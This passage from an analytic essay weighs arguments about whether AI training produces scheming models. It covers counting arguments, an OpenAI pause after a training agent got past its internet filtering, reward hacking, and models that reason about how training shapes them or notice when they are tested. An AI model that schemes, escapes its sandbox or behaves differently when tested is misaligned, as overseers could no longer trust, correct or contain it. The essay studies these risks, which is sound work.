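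Belrose's analogy with policing does not answer the competition argument, because police deal with rule-breakers, and an AI that wins customers, buys more computers and copies itself may break no rules. Mowshowitz allowed that humans could perhaps survive through their own efforts, so his argument is a better reason to reject the idea that humans will survive by default than to think they cannot survive. Those efforts would probably have to include a worldwide agreement on what AIs may do, and Belrose's two objections to a global pause would also apply to that agreement.

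### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI briefly paused some of its work in September 2026. An agent training on a search task was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the company's internet filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

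The pause shows that a company can stop after a specific failure, work on the cause and start again. OpenAI found the gap by running a capable agent, which fits Belrose's argument about feedback. Its decision to stop running such agents while it dealt with the problem fits Mowshowitz's view that learning from models step by step also requires being able to stop.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause is almost no evidence about how a global pause would go. At the rate of progress Belrose assumed, chips improve by less than 1% in eleven days, so no overhang could build up. OpenAI paused voluntarily, without inspectors or a treaty, so the episode cannot show whether enforcement leads to tyranny. The pause also required nothing of rival companies. When OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost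 on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reported.

OpenAI has since argued for rules that would cover its competitors. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, the company said that its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI proposed a series of shared thresholds. At each one, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal resembles the plan Mowshowitz described in his answer to Roon, but OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

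## Counting arguments and the burden of proof

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would depend on tests, which a scheming AI would try to pass. Such an AI behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own goals. Besides having a bad goal, it must care about what happens after its current task, understand that training can alter it, and conclude that cooperating for now is the best way to get what it wants. In their essay on counting arguments, Belrose and Pope argued that there is very little reason to expect such an AI.

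### Carlsmith's two arguments

Their main target was Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which contains two versions of the counting argument. In the strict version, a system that does not scheme needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now helps it achieve that goal later. More kinds of schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

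The hazy version claims only that there seem to be "lots of ways" a model could end up scheming and still score well, and that the possibility therefore deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them. Carlsmith admitted in the report that this was "not especially principled", but when he commented on a draft of the essay, he emphasised that he found it the most compelling version. Belrose and Pope thought their criticisms applied to it equally well.

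### The parallel with overfitting

Their main criticism is that the same reasoning gives a false answer about overfitting, which researchers understand better. A network overfits when it learns its training examples but gets new ones wrong. Suppose a trained network has to answer yes or no to ten questions it has never seen. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely right. If all of them were equally likely, the network would have less than a 0.1% chance of a perfect score and about a 1% chance of getting at least nine right, but trained networks often do that well.

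Belrose and Pope used a much larger case, where a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer the remaining problems has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways get most of the sums wrong. The network still learned to solve problems it had not seen. By the counting argument, larger networks should also do worse, since they can represent more bad solutions, but they usually generalise better.

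Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent bad solutions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for making mistakes on a separate set of examples, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, while the networks rewarded for mistakes stayed below 53%, although their weights were often quite close to those of the ordinarily trained network. Gradient descent therefore avoids bad solutions that are both available and nearby.

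I don't think the strict argument works, because it treats every possibility as equally likely. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference, and its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the options are that an AI schemes or that it does not, the principle gives scheming a 50% chance. If we instead list every goal an AI might have, the chance rises to almost 100%, though we have learned nothing new about the AI.

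### What the parallel leaves open

Several researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth in the comments, defended a corrected version of the counting argument. Hubinger proposed counting the ways of building each rule, not just the rules themselves. Suppose a network has 100 on-off switches. A simple rule that fixes 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2^80 settings produce it. A rule that fixes 30 is produced by only 2^70. A random setting is therefore 1,024 times as likely to produce the simpler rule. This kind of counting predicts that networks will generalise, so the parallel with overfitting does not refute it.

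The corrected argument needs an account of which goals are simple for a real network. One commenter thought the intended goal would do badly on simplicity too. An instruction to adopt whatever goal the network's random starting numbers happen to specify is very short, and the simplest goal would probably not be one anyone wanted. Another commenter replied that the argument now depended entirely on simplicity. The number of wrong answers matters little when a few answers are much more probable than the rest. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, for example, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true figure is near 60%.

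The same commenter cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin always lay at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the altered levels, so the result supports Belrose and Pope's view that training tends to find a sensible rule.

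But developers can see when an agent runs past the coin, and they can detect overfitting by testing a network on new examples. A capable schemer would get those examples right, because failing would expose it. Success on new examples is Belrose and Pope's main evidence that training generalises as people want, but it does little to distinguish an honest system from a competent schemer. The defender of the corrected argument made a similar point, while agreeing that agents like the one in the coin game were far from capable of scheming.

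Belrose and Pope did offer some reasons to think that training disfavours schemers. They said that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. They also said that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. These are the right kind of argument because they address what training favours, but the essay gives them only a few lines and leaves the details to a future post. The first is also weaker now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, since the whole chain no longer has to fit into one pass through the network.

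Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less. Their 1% estimate for AI catastrophe is broader, since it also covers other ways misaligned AI could cause one. But refuting one argument for scheming is not enough to bring its probability down to 0.1%. To get there from 10%, someone would need evidence about 110 times more likely if AIs do not scheme than if they do. The hazy counting argument is a reason not to start at 0.1%. Belrose and Pope replied that the same argument would once have justified giving substantial weight to overfitting. Giving overfitting that weight was reasonable before the experiments on it, and nobody has yet run experiments that settle the question of scheming.

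### Whether an AI has a goal to hide

A defender of the strict argument could say that goals are different from answers to addition problems. The philosopher Michael Huemer would allow the principle of indifference only for whatever is most basic in an explanation. If an AI had a kind of slot containing its goal, and the rest of its machinery served that goal, we might be entitled to count goals even though we could not count behaviours.

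Belrose and Pope rejected this view. They thought an AI learns a collection of habits, much as in Pope's shard theory, and that a "goal" is a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. General machinery that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources to keep, and networks trained for a whole task usually do better than ones assembled from reusable parts.

They also argued that a system with an explicit internal objective might not pursue that objective generally. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose operation plans and a second program to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it searches through enough plans, it may choose one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. Nothing would lead it to choose a plan to blackmail the administrators, because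 the second program learned to recognise risky operations from past records and would not give blackmail an especially good score.

The example shows that a search for a low score need not lead to scheming, but it is less reassuring about an AI that works out the consequences of its actions for itself. Scheming can also be described without mentioning a hidden goal, as cooperating while the AI thinks people can correct it and stopping when it thinks they can't. Belrose and Pope may be right about what goals are, but that does not tell us whether training will produce this behaviour.

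### Mowshowitz's view of deception

Mowshowitz's *AI #54*, published in early March 2024, does not mention the essay, but two of its general remarks are relevant. He wrote that we should expect AIs to seem more helpful as they become more capable, and that this is no evidence that everything will turn out fine later. The second claim is slightly too strong. Helpful behaviour is at least evidence that an AI is not both hostile and bad at hiding it, though it is weak evidence about whether an AI is hostile and able to hide it well.

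His other remark was about research on language models that act on the world and then respond to the results. In the researchers' example, a model asked to increase engagement on Twitter could reread its earlier posts and make them more controversial. They called this reward hacking, which means finding an unwanted way to score well. Mowshowitz thought the model was just doing what it had been told. He thought people were wrong to treat deception and reward hacking as distinct malfunctions, because both are part of almost everything that AIs and humans do and become more serious as capabilities grow.

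This worry differs from Carlsmith's because it does not require counting goals, or a point in training at which an honest system becomes a schemer. If Mowshowitz is right, even a reliable 0.1% estimate for full scheming would leave out most of the deception he is concerned about. But writing provocative posts for clicks is very different from planning to outlast training, so it is only weak evidence that a system will scheme in that way.

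### Who has to prove what

The hazy argument depends on putting the burden of proof on people who doubt scheming, because it gives scheming substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. In her pause essay, Belrose put the burden on people who want a moratorium.

In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz objected to a different use of the burden of proof. He was discussing people who put the risk of disaster substantially below 1% even if superintelligence is built, so his objection was not aimed at Belrose and Pope's figure of about 1%. He thought such people demand an exact story of how the disaster happens and then multiply the probabilities of its steps. In doing so, they assume that making entities smarter than humans is safe until someone identifies a specific danger.

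In an invented example, a story with seven steps, each with a 50% chance, has a probability of about 0.8%. If there are ten independent stories like it, the chance that at least one comes true is about 7.5%. Nobody can list every such story in advance, so multiplying the probabilities of one story's steps will understate the total risk. The same method can also make survival look too unlikely, if someone demands a detailed story of how humanity survives and ignores the other ways it could.

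The best case for Belrose's presumption starts with the harms of a moratorium, which would delay useful technology and require governments to stop people from doing something that may be harmless. She also feared that enforcing it worldwide could lead to tyranny. People have also often been wrong about new technologies. In *AI #41*, Mowshowitz discussed public fears of genetically modified food and rejected the claim that it is unsafe to eat. He took the possibility of a rare but widespread crop failure more seriously, but still thought the facts favoured going ahead. So he does not demand that every new technology be proved safe first.

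The case for the opposite presumption is that those technologies did not compete with people for control. Mowshowitz argued that leaving technology to run its course has worked because humans were the most powerful decision-makers, and that we have no such record with anything more capable than us. He compared this with the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal authority, but Altman had more ways to get what he wanted. Formal control can therefore fail even among people of roughly similar intelligence. However, Altman's support came from other people, and an AI would also have to get support from somewhere. A failure with superintelligence might also be impossible to correct, so there is reason to ask for more evidence beforehand than we would for a new food.

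I find the second case stronger for superintelligence, and the first stronger for the models that existed in 2023. Mowshowitz proposed something close to this division as common ground. People who worry about AI would mostly leave weaker systems to existing law, and people who don't would agree to step in if an AI showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Both groups would prepare for that. He doubted that waiting for an obvious warning would work, because there may not be one and institutions are slow to change.

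### Models that reason about their own training

One ingredient of scheming is an AI's understanding that its behaviour in training affects what it becomes. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports relevant evidence from a Chinese language model. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming. While reading transcripts of standard tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its outputs might be used in training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

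They called this update-aware reasoning. A schemer would need it to protect a bad goal from training, but GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. The finding gives some support to both sides. Part of the thinking that scheming requires appeared without anyone asking for it, which makes the 0.1% estimate harder to defend. But if training picked goals roughly at random, as the strict counting argument suggests, the model would be very unlikely to end up protecting the intended ones.

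Their best guess was that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which models get better at working out what will earn a reward. OpenAI had seen related behaviour in its own models and called it metagaming. By the end of reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, some models reasoned about their situation so elaborately that researchers had trouble telling whether they thought they were being tested. A model could also recognise a test of alignment and wrongly conclude that it would be rewarded for following even dangerous instructions.

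If Mowshowitz's 2024 view of deception is right, we should expect more ambiguous cases like these as models improve. Belrose and Pope's essay suggests asking what behaviour a model was rewarded for or shown in training before supposing that it has a hidden goal.

None of this establishes how common scheming is. Højmark and Newman say "occasionally" without giving a rate, and researchers are more likely to notice unusual transcripts. Belrose and Pope estimated the probability that a future AI schemes, and even a precise rate of suspicious reasoning would not give us that probability. If researchers read 3,000 independent transcripts and found no visible signs of scheming, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 transcripts contained such signs. But a model that knew it was being tested could still be scheming and keeping those signs out of its transcripts.

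Claude Mythos 5.2, a model made by Anthropic, often seems to notice tests. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to check whether it treated a situation as a test and let that affect a significant choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, pointed out that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic said little or nothing about how the model's behaviour changed as a result. The model could have become more careful, more obedient or more honest, and each would have different implications for how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

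Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for update-aware reasoning throughout training, since a finished model may no longer show how this reasoning developed. They also urge developers to publish any cases they find.
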